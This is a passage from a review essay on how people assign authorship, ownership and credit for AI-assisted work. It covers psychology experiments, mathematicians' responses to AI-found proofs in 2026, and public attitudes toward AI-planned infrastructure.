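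The instructions may partly explain the high score for artists. Before the contest, the researchers told participants that such models learn patterns from human-created content like paintings and photographs. In Bara's experiment, a similar short text changed how acceptable people found AI images. Someone who comes across an AI picture online may not think of the training data.

Polls on training data have had similar results. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 54% of US adults said generative AI programs need to credit their sources. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 UK adults, 67% supported making companies pay creators for the content they use, and 9% opposed it, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. The publisher that commissioned the poll would benefit from such payments. The question was also about money, and someone can think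 a company should pay writers for copying their work without regarding them as authors of what the AI produces.

The low score for companies may not apply to scientific discoveries. DALL-E's developer had no part in choosing or describing the images, but an Anthropic employee worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. When the developer is also the user, people can credit it for the work without deciding whether building a tool makes a company an author.

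Users may also lose some credit because they don't claim it. The people who made the images in Lima and colleagues' contest rated themselves 0.85 points lower as authors than rival contestants rated them. They scored their pictures 1.7 points higher than those rivals did, on a scale from 0 to 10, so they weren't being modest about the pictures. The researchers suggest users may know that authorship brings liability as well as benefits.

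## Whether people feel that work made with AI is their own

People who make something with AI often hesitate to call themselves its author, as the entrants in the DALL-E art contest did, but they don't necessarily name the AI instead. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had people produce postcards with GPT-3, a 2020 language model. In two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI-generated text, but they often did not publicly say that an AI had written it.

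The researchers called this the AI ghostwriter effect, because ghostwriters also go without credit. Personalising the text to the user didn't change the effect. In the second experiment, some participants believed their ghostwriter was human. They were more willing to accept that the text belonged to a human ghostwriter than to an AI, so the gap between what they felt and what they declared was even wider, and they justified it in similar ways. Bias against AI therefore doesn't fully explain why people left it uncredited.

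Few people would expect a credit on a postcard, which is a private message. The experiments also took place before journals such as *Nature* had policies on crediting AI. Writers now have clearer rules, but they may also have more to lose by following them, since people pay less to workers who use AI.

### How much of the work people do themselves

Draxler's participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, studied this by controlling how much people wrote. Each of 31 participants produced four stories of 150–200 words, each about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone and prompted GPT-3.5 for the other three. After each story, they rated on 7-point scales how much they felt it was their own and how mentally demanding the task had been.

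| What the participant wrote | Average words written | Mental demand | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt of about 3 words | 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| A prompt of 50–100 words | 67 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| A prompt of 150–200 words | 160 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| The whole story, without AI | 171 | 4.1 | 6.3 |

People who wrote more felt more ownership, but effort can't fully explain this. With the longest prompts, participants wrote nearly as many words as when they worked alone and found the task about as demanding, yet their sense of ownership was 1.7 points lower. They had done most of the work of writing a story before the AI turned it into a different text. In a second experiment with even longer prompts, ownership stopped rising once the prompt was about as long as the story.

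Joshi and Vogel also got people to write longer prompts without setting a minimum length, by making them hold down the submit button for longer when their prompt was short.

The sample was small, and participants who wrote under all four conditions may have exaggerated the differences. But the gap between giving a three-word prompt and writing a story alone was 4.5 points out of a possible 6, so it is unlikely to be an artefact.

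In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) studied how using AI might reduce people's sense of ownership. They had 138 people complete a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. People who used the assistant felt that they had less control over the text, that they had put less of themselves into it, that they knew it less well and that it matched them less closely. As the theory of psychological ownership predicts, they also felt less ownership of the text. They felt less responsible for it too, and their lower sense of ownership statistically accounted for that whole drop.

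Observers don't seem to hold people less responsible for a text when AI wrote it. Earp and colleagues' participants did not clearly blame Robin less for a harmful post when AI had written it. If users feel less responsible for AI text but others hold them just as responsible, they may check it less carefully than their readers expect.

But Rose and colleagues randomly assigned only the use of AI, so their mediation analysis has the same weakness as the ones in the AI art studies. Joshi and Vogel's evidence is stronger on one point, because they set how much each person had to write.

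### Works that people choose to make with AI

Short tasks for strangers may reveal little about how people feel towards a song or novel they care about. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three studies of 651 participants and their own creative work. In the first, 201 Americans who regularly used AI each described one work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They reported feeling less authentic while making the AI-assisted work (4.95 out of 7, against 6.14 for the work made alone). They also felt that it reflected less of who they were (4.45 against 5.77).

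A preregistered study of 250 people in the UK found nearly the same gaps. Participants also reported more guilt, shame and disgust over their AI-assisted work, but the averages were below 2 out of 7, so most people felt very little of these emotions.

Carson and colleagues attribute much of the loss of authenticity to a perceived lack of love in the work. Participants in the UK study thought that their AI-assisted work contained less love, which accounted for about 55% of the authenticity gap when the researchers considered it alone. Love still accounted for more of the gap than effort, quality, uniqueness or price when they considered all five together. However, saying that a song contains love may mean nearly the same thing as saying that you felt authentic while writing it.

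A more serious problem is that participants in these two studies chose which works to describe. If people save AI for projects they care less about, the AI-assisted work would feel less personal even if AI had no effect. In the American study, 20 people described a craft or hobby project they had made alone, and only 4 described one made with AI.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) found signs of this kind of selection in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*. In August 2026 they asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own work and one that did not. The tasks that did not feel like their own were often routine emails, lookups or formatting. One respondent described a task they "would have rather not have had to do".

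Respondents felt that AI-assisted work was their own when they led it, rewrote the output or went back and forth with the AI, but not when they only approved suggestions. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. Another did not feel that a program was theirs because they did not understand the code, and did not feel responsible for fixing it. That fits the link between ownership and responsibility in Rose and colleagues' experiment. Bad output sometimes helped people feel ownership, because they worked out what they wanted by disagreeing with it.

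Respondents were less likely to say they definitely could have done a task without AI if the work felt like their own (42%) than if it did not (63%). One person had given up writing children's books because they could not draw the pictures they imagined. They later used AI to illustrate the books and felt that the pictures were theirs, though they had drawn none of them.

This makes more sense if feeling ownership comes from deciding what the work should be and being able to reject what falls short than if it comes mainly from labour. Joshi and Vogel's participants couldn't reject anything, since they could submit each prompt only once and had to accept the story they got. They might have felt more ownership of a story from a short prompt if they had been allowed to send it back ten times.

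Wei and colleagues' survey is more useful for suggesting such explanations than for testing them. They recruited respondents through their own professional networks, social media and university mailing lists, and most respondents were heavy users of AI. Only 64 people described at least one task, so the gap between 42% and 63% amounts to about a dozen people.

### Hiding AI use and forgetting it

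Wei and colleagues also asked whether people would tell others they had used AI. Their answers had little to do with how proud they were of the work. Some feared that a simple AI label would make people think they had done nothing, a reasonable fear given how much credit AI users lose. "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma," one respondent wrote. Several would mention AI only if they could explain what it had done. Others would tell their colleagues but not their clients.

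The people most willing to disclose their use of AI often felt that the work was not theirs. One said they would admit that AI had generated almost everything, because hiding it would mean "taking way more credit than I deserve". People who hide their use of AI may therefore feel much more ownership of the work than people who disclose it.

Some people don't mention the AI because they have forgotten what it did. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 184 people each came up with 40 ideas for practical problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and, for each one they remembered working on, had to say whether they had come up with the idea with or without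 AI support.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 85 |
| AI | AI | 79% | 79 |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80 |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 80 |

When people had written up an AI's idea in their own words, they wrongly claimed the idea as their own in 62% of cases, more than the 50% expected from guessing. They were almost as confident in these wrong answers as in their correct ones, so they had little reason to suspect a mistake.

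The pattern suggests that people used the sentence as a clue to who had come up with the idea. They saw only the sentence in the second session, and anyone who recognised it as their own writing could easily assume that the idea was theirs too. This misled them when the idea and the sentence had different sources. For example, when AI had written the sentence, people attributed 36% of their own ideas to AI.

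The true error rate may be lower. The experiment counted an idea as AI-generated if the participant had the chatbot at the time, so anyone who thought of an idea unaided while the chatbot was open would be marked wrong for remembering correctly. The participants also had no stake in the ideas and produced dozens of them in about 75 minutes. Scientists are less likely to forget where the central idea of a major paper came from, but they could well forget who suggested a minor step.

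Zindulka and colleagues did not ask participants whether the ideas felt like their own. But if people come to think that an AI's idea was theirs, their sense of ownership may grow over time, and studies that measure it right after the task would miss the increase.

### Whether ownership affects what people do

Lower ownership scores matter more if people also behave differently. For *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on personal goals at the start of 2026. They asked 470 Americans who had not made New Year's resolutions to write at least 100 words about the past year. Half, chosen at random, then wrote three goals for themselves. The other half received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word.

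The AI's goals scored higher than the goals people wrote themselves for qualities such as being specific, measurable and achievable (4.69 against 3.70 out of 5). But people felt less ownership of the AI's goals, rating it 4.19 out of 7 on average, against 6.22 for their own (*d* = 1.38). They were also less committed to the AI's goals (4.53 against 6.05). The gap in ownership was about 55% larger among people with low confidence in their own abilities than among those with high confidence, and the researchers suspect that less confident people are the most likely to ask AI for help.

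Two weeks later, 332 of the participants came back. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete step towards two or more of them, compared with 46.6% of those with AI-written goals. People also remembered their own goals better, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines to aid memory.

This is the best evidence so far that losing ownership to AI has consequences, but in a mediation analysis, ownership accounted for only about 32% of the difference in action, and the estimate was so imprecise that the true share could be close to zero. Chi and colleagues call the causal direction unambiguous because participants rated their ownership before they had a chance to act. That timing rules out the possibility that acting on a goal created the earlier feeling of ownership, but the two could still have a common cause. A goal that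 suits someone's existing plans will feel more like theirs and is also more likely to get done, and people know their own plans better than an AI can from a short reflection.

The measure of action may also have favoured the goals people wrote themselves. Participants reported their own actions, and it is easier to claim a step towards "getting fitter" than towards running three kilometres every Tuesday.

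Much of AI's apparent effect on ownership may come from letting anyone else do the work. Nobody in the experiment received goals from another person, and a human coach who handed over three finished goals to copy out might have had the same effect. Joshi and Vogel, Rose and colleagues, and Carson and colleagues in their first two studies also compared AI-assisted work with work people did without AI. Of these experiments on makers, only the second by Draxler and colleagues included a human ghostwriter, and people gave up even more ownership to the human than to the AI.

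### When people only learn that AI did the work

Most people will hear about AI's achievements without having helped make them, and this news could change how willing they are to contribute something themselves. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) tested this in *When AI Does the Work*, using nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants rated three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. The researchers told some participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and others that "AI-powered marketing software" had. At the end, they invited everyone to add a slogan of their own.

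About 26% of participants did so. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the average. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true drop between about 0.7 and 6 points.

The drop came mainly from the Netherlands, where it was about 4.4 points. In the United States it was about half a point and could easily have been due to chance. These results don't show that the Dutch and the Americans react differently, because the difference between the two countries was not statistically significant, and the American estimate is so imprecise that a drop as large as the Dutch one is still possible.

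Nikolova and colleagues could not say why people contributed less. They suggest that people may have felt less ownership of the task or worried that AI would replace them, but they measured neither. The AI label made rating the slogans feel only slightly less meaningful (by about 0.08 points on a 7-point scale), but it reduced trust in the author's ability to write a good slogan by almost 0.4 points out of 5. Lower trust probably doesn't explain the drop in contributions, though, because trust fell more in the United States, where contributions barely changed.

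*Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) appears to have found the opposite, reporting that people become more confident in their own creative ability when they see work they think AI made. In one of its experiments, 400 people read a short story about rain. Those who thought generative AI had written it rated their confidence that they could write a better one at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.9 among those who thought another survey participant had. 23.5% of the AI group then accepted an offer to write their own story, compared with 14.5% of the other group.

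Reich and Teeny found the same rise in confidence with jokes, drawings, cartoon captions and a poem by Robert Frost. They think this happens because people judge their own ability against that of whoever made the work, and rank AI below an ordinary person at creative tasks. Consistent with this, when people read a factual paragraph about rain instead of a story, they thought AI and a person were about equally able to write it, and the label made no difference to their confidence.

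In the caption experiment, people who had seen an "AI" caption rated their own captions funnier than the other group rated theirs, but three independent raters found the two groups' captions equally funny. In Sachin Waikar's article for the Kellogg School of Management, Teeny said that showing people AI-generated content "gets the train to leave the station" but may not help it reach a different destination.

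The two teams' results are in tension, and the most obvious difference between their experiments doesn't explain why. Reich and Teeny compared AI with an ordinary survey participant, while Nikolova and colleagues compared it with a professional. If people gain confidence from ranking AI below a person, they should gain at least as much when that person is a professional. Participants in the slogan experiment did trust the AI less than the professional. Reich and Teeny's account could still hold if amateurs don't compare themselves with professionals at all, but Nikolova and colleagues did not ask about confidence.

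A more likely explanation is that people had different reasons to write. Reich and Teeny offered the story as an exercise, so people mainly had to decide whether they could do it well. The water campaign already had three slogans, so people may also have wondered whether it needed a fourth. An AI label could make someone both more confident of writing a good slogan and less convinced that there was any point, so the two results may not conflict.

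One of the results may also not hold up. The difference in willingness to write a story came from a single experiment and amounts to about 18 people out of 400. Participants only had to say yes and could then leave without writing anything. The slogan experiment counted slogans that people wrote, but found a clear drop in only one country. Nikolova and colleagues note that in Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers who went on to the typing task copied about 19% more words if they had seen the AI label. This doesn't settle the matter, because those readers had chosen to continue and copying text isn't a creative contribution.

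To find out, researchers could offer the same writing task to some people as an exercise and to others as a contribution to a real campaign. They could credit the examples to an AI, an amateur or a professional, then measure people's confidence and examine what they write. They should also ask whether the campaign feels like "ours", because neither team measured feelings of ownership.

### From personal tasks to public change

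A postcard, a story or a New Year's goal belongs to one person, who can usually finish, change or drop it without asking anybody. The slogan experiment took only a few minutes. A vaccine or a railway designed by AI would have millions of users, most of whom would never write a prompt or reject a draft, so they could not come to feel ownership in the ways these experiments studied. If they felt that the railway was theirs, it would be for other reasons, such as having voted for it, paid for it or lived beside it.

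The link between ownership and action may also work differently for public projects. Chi and colleagues' participants had to carry out their goals themselves, so nothing happened if they lost interest, whereas a railway can go ahead while most residents ignore it. Residents who feel that the railway isn't theirs might do nothing or might oppose it at a planning meeting, and researchers can't predict which from a study of personal goals.

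## How mathematicians and scientists responded to AI discoveries in 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved, or helped people solve, some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had trained for years to do this work, and many made their living from it, so they had far more at stake than volunteers who rate poems in an experiment. They responded with petitions, essays and a survey. These record how a profession reacted to real achievements but, unlike a label experiment, they do not isolate the effect of crediting AI.

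### Two proofs with different authors

In November, Alpoge, the Anthropic mathematician, posted a four-page announcement on his website of the Riemann proof he had found with Claude. He published the proof the same day, as Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The work took about six weeks, and members of the Lean community independently compiled the code and confirmed the result, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Nobody has read the whole proof, and Alpoge estimates that a version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages.

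Anthropic's December paper, which *Go Check Yourself* audited, settles the invariant subspace problem, and this time Claude signed the paper. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. The paper constructs a counterexample, so the answer is no.

The same company therefore credited an employee with one proof and its model with another, partly because the work was done differently. Alpoge described repeated attempts that he steered. But the choice also required a decision about who can be an author, and many mathematicians had already taken a position on that. In June, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) stated that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated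 systems". The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Its rule prevents Claude from being the author of a proof that it found, even though Alpoge can be the author of one that he has not fully mastered.

The rule exists mainly because authors take credit for a result and also answer for its correctness. Computer checking weakens this reason a little, because Lean confirms the logic no matter who signs the paper. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the paper cites earlier work, and colleagues can hold only a person responsible for that.

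### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Most of the public argument took place before either proof. According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that it had used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion always stay well behaved or can break down and give infinite values, and there is a $1 million prize for solving it.

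Many of the complaints were about OpenAI's conduct. Alpoge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been making progress on the problem, and some mathematicians were upset that OpenAI started working on it after hearing rumours of their progress. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, describes the complaints in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Critics also alleged that OpenAI had failed to give proper attribution and respect confidentiality. OpenAI has denied that its model learned from private conversations about the problem. In November Alpoge and Buckmaster posted a stronger result of their own, in which the equations break down without an outside force driving the fluid.

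In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), a doctoral student at Brown University recounts hearing that OpenAI offered to share authorship with a mathematician who had long worked on a problem the company had solved, and that the mathematician flatly refused. This is hearsay, but if it is true, shared credit did not satisfy the mathematician, perhaps because accepting it would have meant approving of how OpenAI got the result.

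On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) reproduces in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that mathematicians solve problems mainly as a means to understanding, while companies use them as a benchmark. They wrote that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They also complained that companies rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or cited the people whose work made them possible. They did not ask for a ban and accepted that AI could speed up genuine understanding.

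Terence Tao's signature attracted attention because he had long been optimistic about AI. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

More than 7,200 people had signed the petition by 16 September, but that figure doesn't show how many mathematicians disagreed with it. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, was more critical in his reply, which appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Doğan agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities and journals had spent decades rewarding results. He thought the medallists had wasted a chance to push for a change in that system.

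### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Young researchers have the most to lose from such changes. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports on an anonymous online survey that three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran from 17 September to 8 October. They asked colleagues elsewhere to send it round their departments, and it also spread through conference group chats. The 268 respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs.

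*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 69.9% of those who answered the question said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. It gives figures for both sides of this and other questions.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | Lower: 70% | Higher: 9% |
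| Getting a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent post | Harder: 76% | Easier: 7% |
| Motivation to do research | Less: 77% | More: 10% |
| Using AI for research | Dislike it: 55% | Like it: 31% |
| AI solving a problem they had worked on | Very unhappy: 33% | Very happy: 2% |

The mood was clearly bad, but the 70% figure does not show how much people's plans changed. Respondents gave only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who had decided to leave. The question also did not mention AI. Most respondents presumably had AI in mind because the survey was about it, but some may have been thinking of the already poor job market.

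The sample may also exaggerate the gloom, because people chose whether to respond and those who were worried had more reason to. Brandenberger and colleagues warn that their survey is not scientifically rigorous and that their own opinions may have influenced the questions and the groups they contacted. But the same people might have been gloomier by December, since nearly all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to open problems, and all of them answered before the Riemann proof.

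A comparison group would help more than a larger sample. Nobody asked young physicists or historians the same questions, or young mathematicians a year earlier, so we can't know how many would have been discouraged anyway. Hagen (2026), in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, later invited mathematicians to describe their economic position along with their opinions. Their answers could show whether people in insecure jobs object to AI more, although Hagen says the exercise won't be rigorous.

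Brandenberger and colleagues published about half of the respondents' optional comments, chosen at random. One respondent had published papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs an AI had found, and said the papers were good for their CV, "but I am not proud of them". Another said that even after following every detail of an AI's proof, it was hard to feel that the insight "truly belongs to me".

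Some worried about losing credit for work they had done without AI. One respondent feared that people now assume everyone uses it. Another felt that their earlier papers, which had taken many hours, were "cheapened" because an AI could probably now produce many of them from a single prompt.

Respondents were more divided about meaning. One compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks, which you can cross, trusting every plank, without ever touching the rock of the valley or learning why the bridge had to stand there. Another said, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine."

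DeepTech reports that when respondents were asked what they liked about mathematics, understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty came ahead of solving problems. Even so, many may not want to leave the solving to AI. More than half would not want a career in which the main creative task was "proof digestion", which means explaining and teaching existing proofs. They may feel that they understand a subject only by struggling with its problems. They may also doubt that anyone would pay them to explain proofs, as one respondent did.

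Several respondents who discussed careers expected universities to save money, and one imagined an administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI for a professor and $40,000 a year on a postdoc. Others said they were being treated differently. One young mathematician felt demoted from collaborator to "machine checker" after different professors repeatedly gave them AI-generated proofs to check. In another case, a laboratory had agreed to work on a problem with little help from AI, but a visiting student who had heard about the group's unfinished work later sent its head an AI's proof.

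### Credit, jobs and distrust of companies

Mathematicians often express several objections at once, but each would need a different remedy. Proper citation and agreed rules on authorship would address complaints about credit, but they wouldn't help a postdoc who loses their position. Someone who distrusts OpenAI might still object even if its papers had perfect references.

The Fields medallists have secure positions, so fear of losing their own jobs can't explain why they objected. Their prestige is at stake, though, because they won much of it by solving problems that AI may soon solve easily. They also wrote of their responsibility for students. Some young researchers were unimpressed, and one complained that declarations by tenured professors serve "absolutely no purpose in alleviating the anxiety of the next generation".

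Not all mathematicians with secure careers object to AI discoveries. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist, called the Riemann proof a good omen and is founding a journal for AI-assisted mathematics, according to DeepTech. He expects machines to supply answers and people to work out the reasons afterwards, with people using their own taste to decide which questions are worth asking.

Distrust of companies is clearest when people object to the publicity. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, told the news agency AFP that the main laboratories are using mathematics to attract investment in a "competition to the death" (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, The Star, 2026). In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), he added that the resulting coverage distorts the purpose of mathematics. This objection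 could apply even to a press release that credited every human contributor.

New funding also drew criticism. In October the Simons Foundation, which supports research in mathematics and science, launched a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. The money will pay for workshops, checks on AI-assisted results and work on standards. One critic calculated that the sum would support only a few dozen two-year postdocs. Others saw the programme as a way to help the companies process their own output.

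Some of the demands are political. Alper and colleagues want governments to regulate the AI industry, protect authors whose work companies use as training data, and build public computing facilities. The German Mathematical Society asked in October whether a few technology giants were hijacking mathematics. This language resembles the collective ownership that Nijs and colleagues studied, so mathematicians may feel that their subject is "ours". But nobody has measured whether the mathematicians who feel this most strongly are the ones who want regulation, and distrust of the companies alone could lead to the same demands.

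### Mathematics as a public good

Juhász argues against holding AI back. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI but refuse because they care more about the understanding they gain from running experiments. The public would be appalled. He argues that keeping AI away from important mathematical problems also deprives the public of something, and that if the problems are not important, it is hard to say why the public should pay anyone to solve them.

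He adds that mathematicians changed what they said they valued at a convenient time. For generations they gave prizes to people who solved old problems and published their work in the best journals. When AI began to solve these problems, some mathematicians said the problems had only ever been a route to theory. He compares people who would ban AI to a coachman who sees the first cars and insists that the real goal of travel is the journey.

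He accepts that people may still value a human proof as a human achievement, much as they value handmade goods. But he sees no reason for the general public to think a purely human solution is better than one found with AI.

This is a strong argument against reserving problems for people, but a weaker one against the Fields medallists, who did not propose that. The comparison with cancer also fits some results better than others. A patient can benefit from a drug without knowing how it works, but few people can do much with the bare fact that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Almost nobody thought it was false, as Pagel points out, and mathematicians had spent a century working out what would follow if it were true. Much of what they hope to gain from a proof is new methods and connections.

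Juhász's argument allows for this, because he has in mind a proof that people can read, study and generalise. A proof of 17 million lines does not yet meet that condition, but mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have begun to write a readable guide to it. The more they succeed, the stronger his case becomes, though it will then also depend on people being willing and paid to do that work.

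Timothy Nguyen goes further in his reply to the medallists, published alongside Doğan's. Nguyen is a mathematician at Google DeepMind, which competes in this field. He observes that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that some proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. He is right that understanding has never been complete, but in the older cases somebody had understood each part, and others could ask that person about it.

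### Credit for what a person had to supply

If AI can do much of the work, mathematicians need another way to decide how much credit a human author deserves. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes that evaluators set aside every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand, and give credit for what remains. That might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation, a new concept, the organisation of a theory or the willingness to take responsibility for the result.

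Under Guo's rule, authors gain little by hiding AI use, because evaluators treat every paper as if AI had done whatever it could. This is useful because evaluators can't reliably tell from a paper's style whether its author used AI, and people may lie about it. One respondent to the survey of young mathematicians thought that some already do. Guo would still ask authors to disclose what the tools did.

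Guo's rule is harsh on people who do the work themselves, though. The people who judged Robin's blog post rewarded effort, but Guo would give a mathematician no extra credit for spending three weeks on a lemma that an AI could prove in an hour. The credit left after subtracting what AI could do also shrinks as AI improves. A paper that was mostly original in January might be mostly reproducible by AI in December, so evaluators would have to fix a date for the comparison. The date of submission would be fairer than the date of a later job application, but a student could still lose credit for years of work while writing a thesis.

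Applied to the two results from November and December, the rule would give Alpoge credit for choosing the Riemann hypothesis and for any guidance Claude needed. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much it needed. For the invariant subspace paper, people may be able to claim little credit beyond choosing the problem and checking the answer.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT (2026) want the profession to rely less on papers and move away from an "ownership culture" centred on who proved what first. Universities would instead judge candidates through talks, discussions, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work. This would help to answer one young mathematician who asked how a hiring committee will know that they are clever if an AI can replicate their papers. But it would take more of the committee's time, and it could favour confident speakers and people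 its members already know.

Journals and prize committees could use Guo's proposal to decide how much of a result to credit to a person, while departments could use Etingof and Gerovitch's to decide whom to hire, even if nobody could agree on who deserved the credit for a theorem.

### Whether AI makes a discovery or takes part in one

Biologists had a similar argument in September over a much smaller result. On the 23rd, Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new molecular biology laboratory, where Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test them in experiments. In 21 hours, a system of 950 agents found a pattern of repeated DNA around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before and that it resembled the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technology.

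MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that some biologists were angry. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Critics also cited earlier research and accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

Those complaints are mostly about how new and important the finding was, and further experiments could settle much of that. The article also asks whether an AI should be credited with a discovery at all, which is not an experimental question. AI companies present their systems as discoverers in their own right, whereas earlier scientists treated a microscope as a tool. Others reply that new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing stock of tools, so naming the AI as the discoverer is misleading.

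Who made the discovery depends partly on what counts as the discovery. The agents noticed the pattern, but people still have to do most of the work of finding out what the enzyme does and putting it to use. The agents also relied on earlier human work, because they searched DNA sequences that scientists had collected over many years. Similarly, one respondent to the mathematicians' survey saw no reason not to credit people with the proofs, because people wrote the research that the models learned from, guided the models and corrected their mistakes.

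However, human discoverers also depend on other people's data, instruments and ideas, and scientists still name them in textbooks and give them prizes. If dependence on others rules out credit for AI, it should also count against a famous laboratory head. Those who want to credit only people therefore need a further reason, such as the responsibility that Alper and colleagues emphasise. Anyone who wants to credit AI has to explain why it deserves more credit than a microscope, and its ability to form its own hypotheses is a better reason than its speed.

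The disagreement may be harder to avoid in mathematics than in biology. Once a computer has checked an AI's proof, the AI may have done all the work that used to earn a mathematician a prize, whereas a biologist still has to test the AI's findings in the laboratory.

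## Public opinion on infrastructure built for AI or planned by it

Most people can ignore AI solving a problem in mathematics, but a wind farm or data centre on the edge of town is harder to ignore, and residents can fight it at a planning meeting or vote out the councillors who approved it. Such projects can involve AI in two ways. AI may help design public works or decide where they go, in which case people can credit or blame it for the result. Or companies may build data centres to run AI, with people doing the planning. Researchers have published little on AI as a planner, but pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about data centres in 2026.

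### Wind farms and budgets that AI helps to plan

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same bridge, road or park and varied only whether an engineer or an AI got the credit. The closest one is about where to put wind turbines. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) ran this preregistered experiment with 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 and report it in *With AI through the energy crisis?* Each participant read about 250 words on how a region picks its sites. In one version, an AI proposes the sites using technical and geographical data, along with data on the residents and how far they accept wind power. In the other, a citizens' council proposes them. Officials at the regional authority have to approve the sites in both.

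Participants who read about the AI agreed less with statements such as "People like me could influence the decision-making process", by 0.23 points on a 5-point scale. This is a small effect (*d* of roughly 0.24). But the two groups did not detectably differ in how fair they found the process or how willing they were to accept the decision. The true gap is probably no more than about 0.1 points for fairness and 0.2 for acceptance, so a large penalty for AI is unlikely.

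Acceptance of the decision was much more strongly associated with people's attitudes to wind power than with their trust in AI. Each one-point increase in favourability towards wind power was associated with a 0.88-point increase in acceptance. Even among those who read about the AI, a one-point increase in trust in AI was associated with an increase of only 0.19 points.

Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The AI replaced a council in which residents meet and argue, so people may have objected to losing the council rather than to the AI. German planners don't routinely use such councils, and the gap might shrink or vanish if the AI replaced ordinary officials.

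The experiment also cannot show whether human sign-off makes AI planning acceptable, because officials made the final decision in both versions. The evidence on this comes from experiments on policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People in those experiments thought procedures were fairer when humans kept a high degree of control, but they did not care much whether a person did all the work or a computer did most of it. If the same holds for public works, most of the objection would go away if officials could really overrule the AI, but it might remain if an official approved 200 recommendations in an afternoon.

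In Spain, Fernández-Martínez and Pasadas del Amo studied how people react when AI divides up public money. For *Either I win or nobody wins*, about 3,000 people took part in a simulated participatory budget, a process in which residents help choose what a government pays for. Participants picked up to three proposals costing no more than €23 million in total. Each then saw the winning proposals and was told that the region had supposedly chosen them by one of four methods: a vote, a vote after people had seen the arguments, an algorithm that the researchers explained, or an algorithm that they did not explain. The researchers fixed the results so that half of the participants in each group saw their own choices win.

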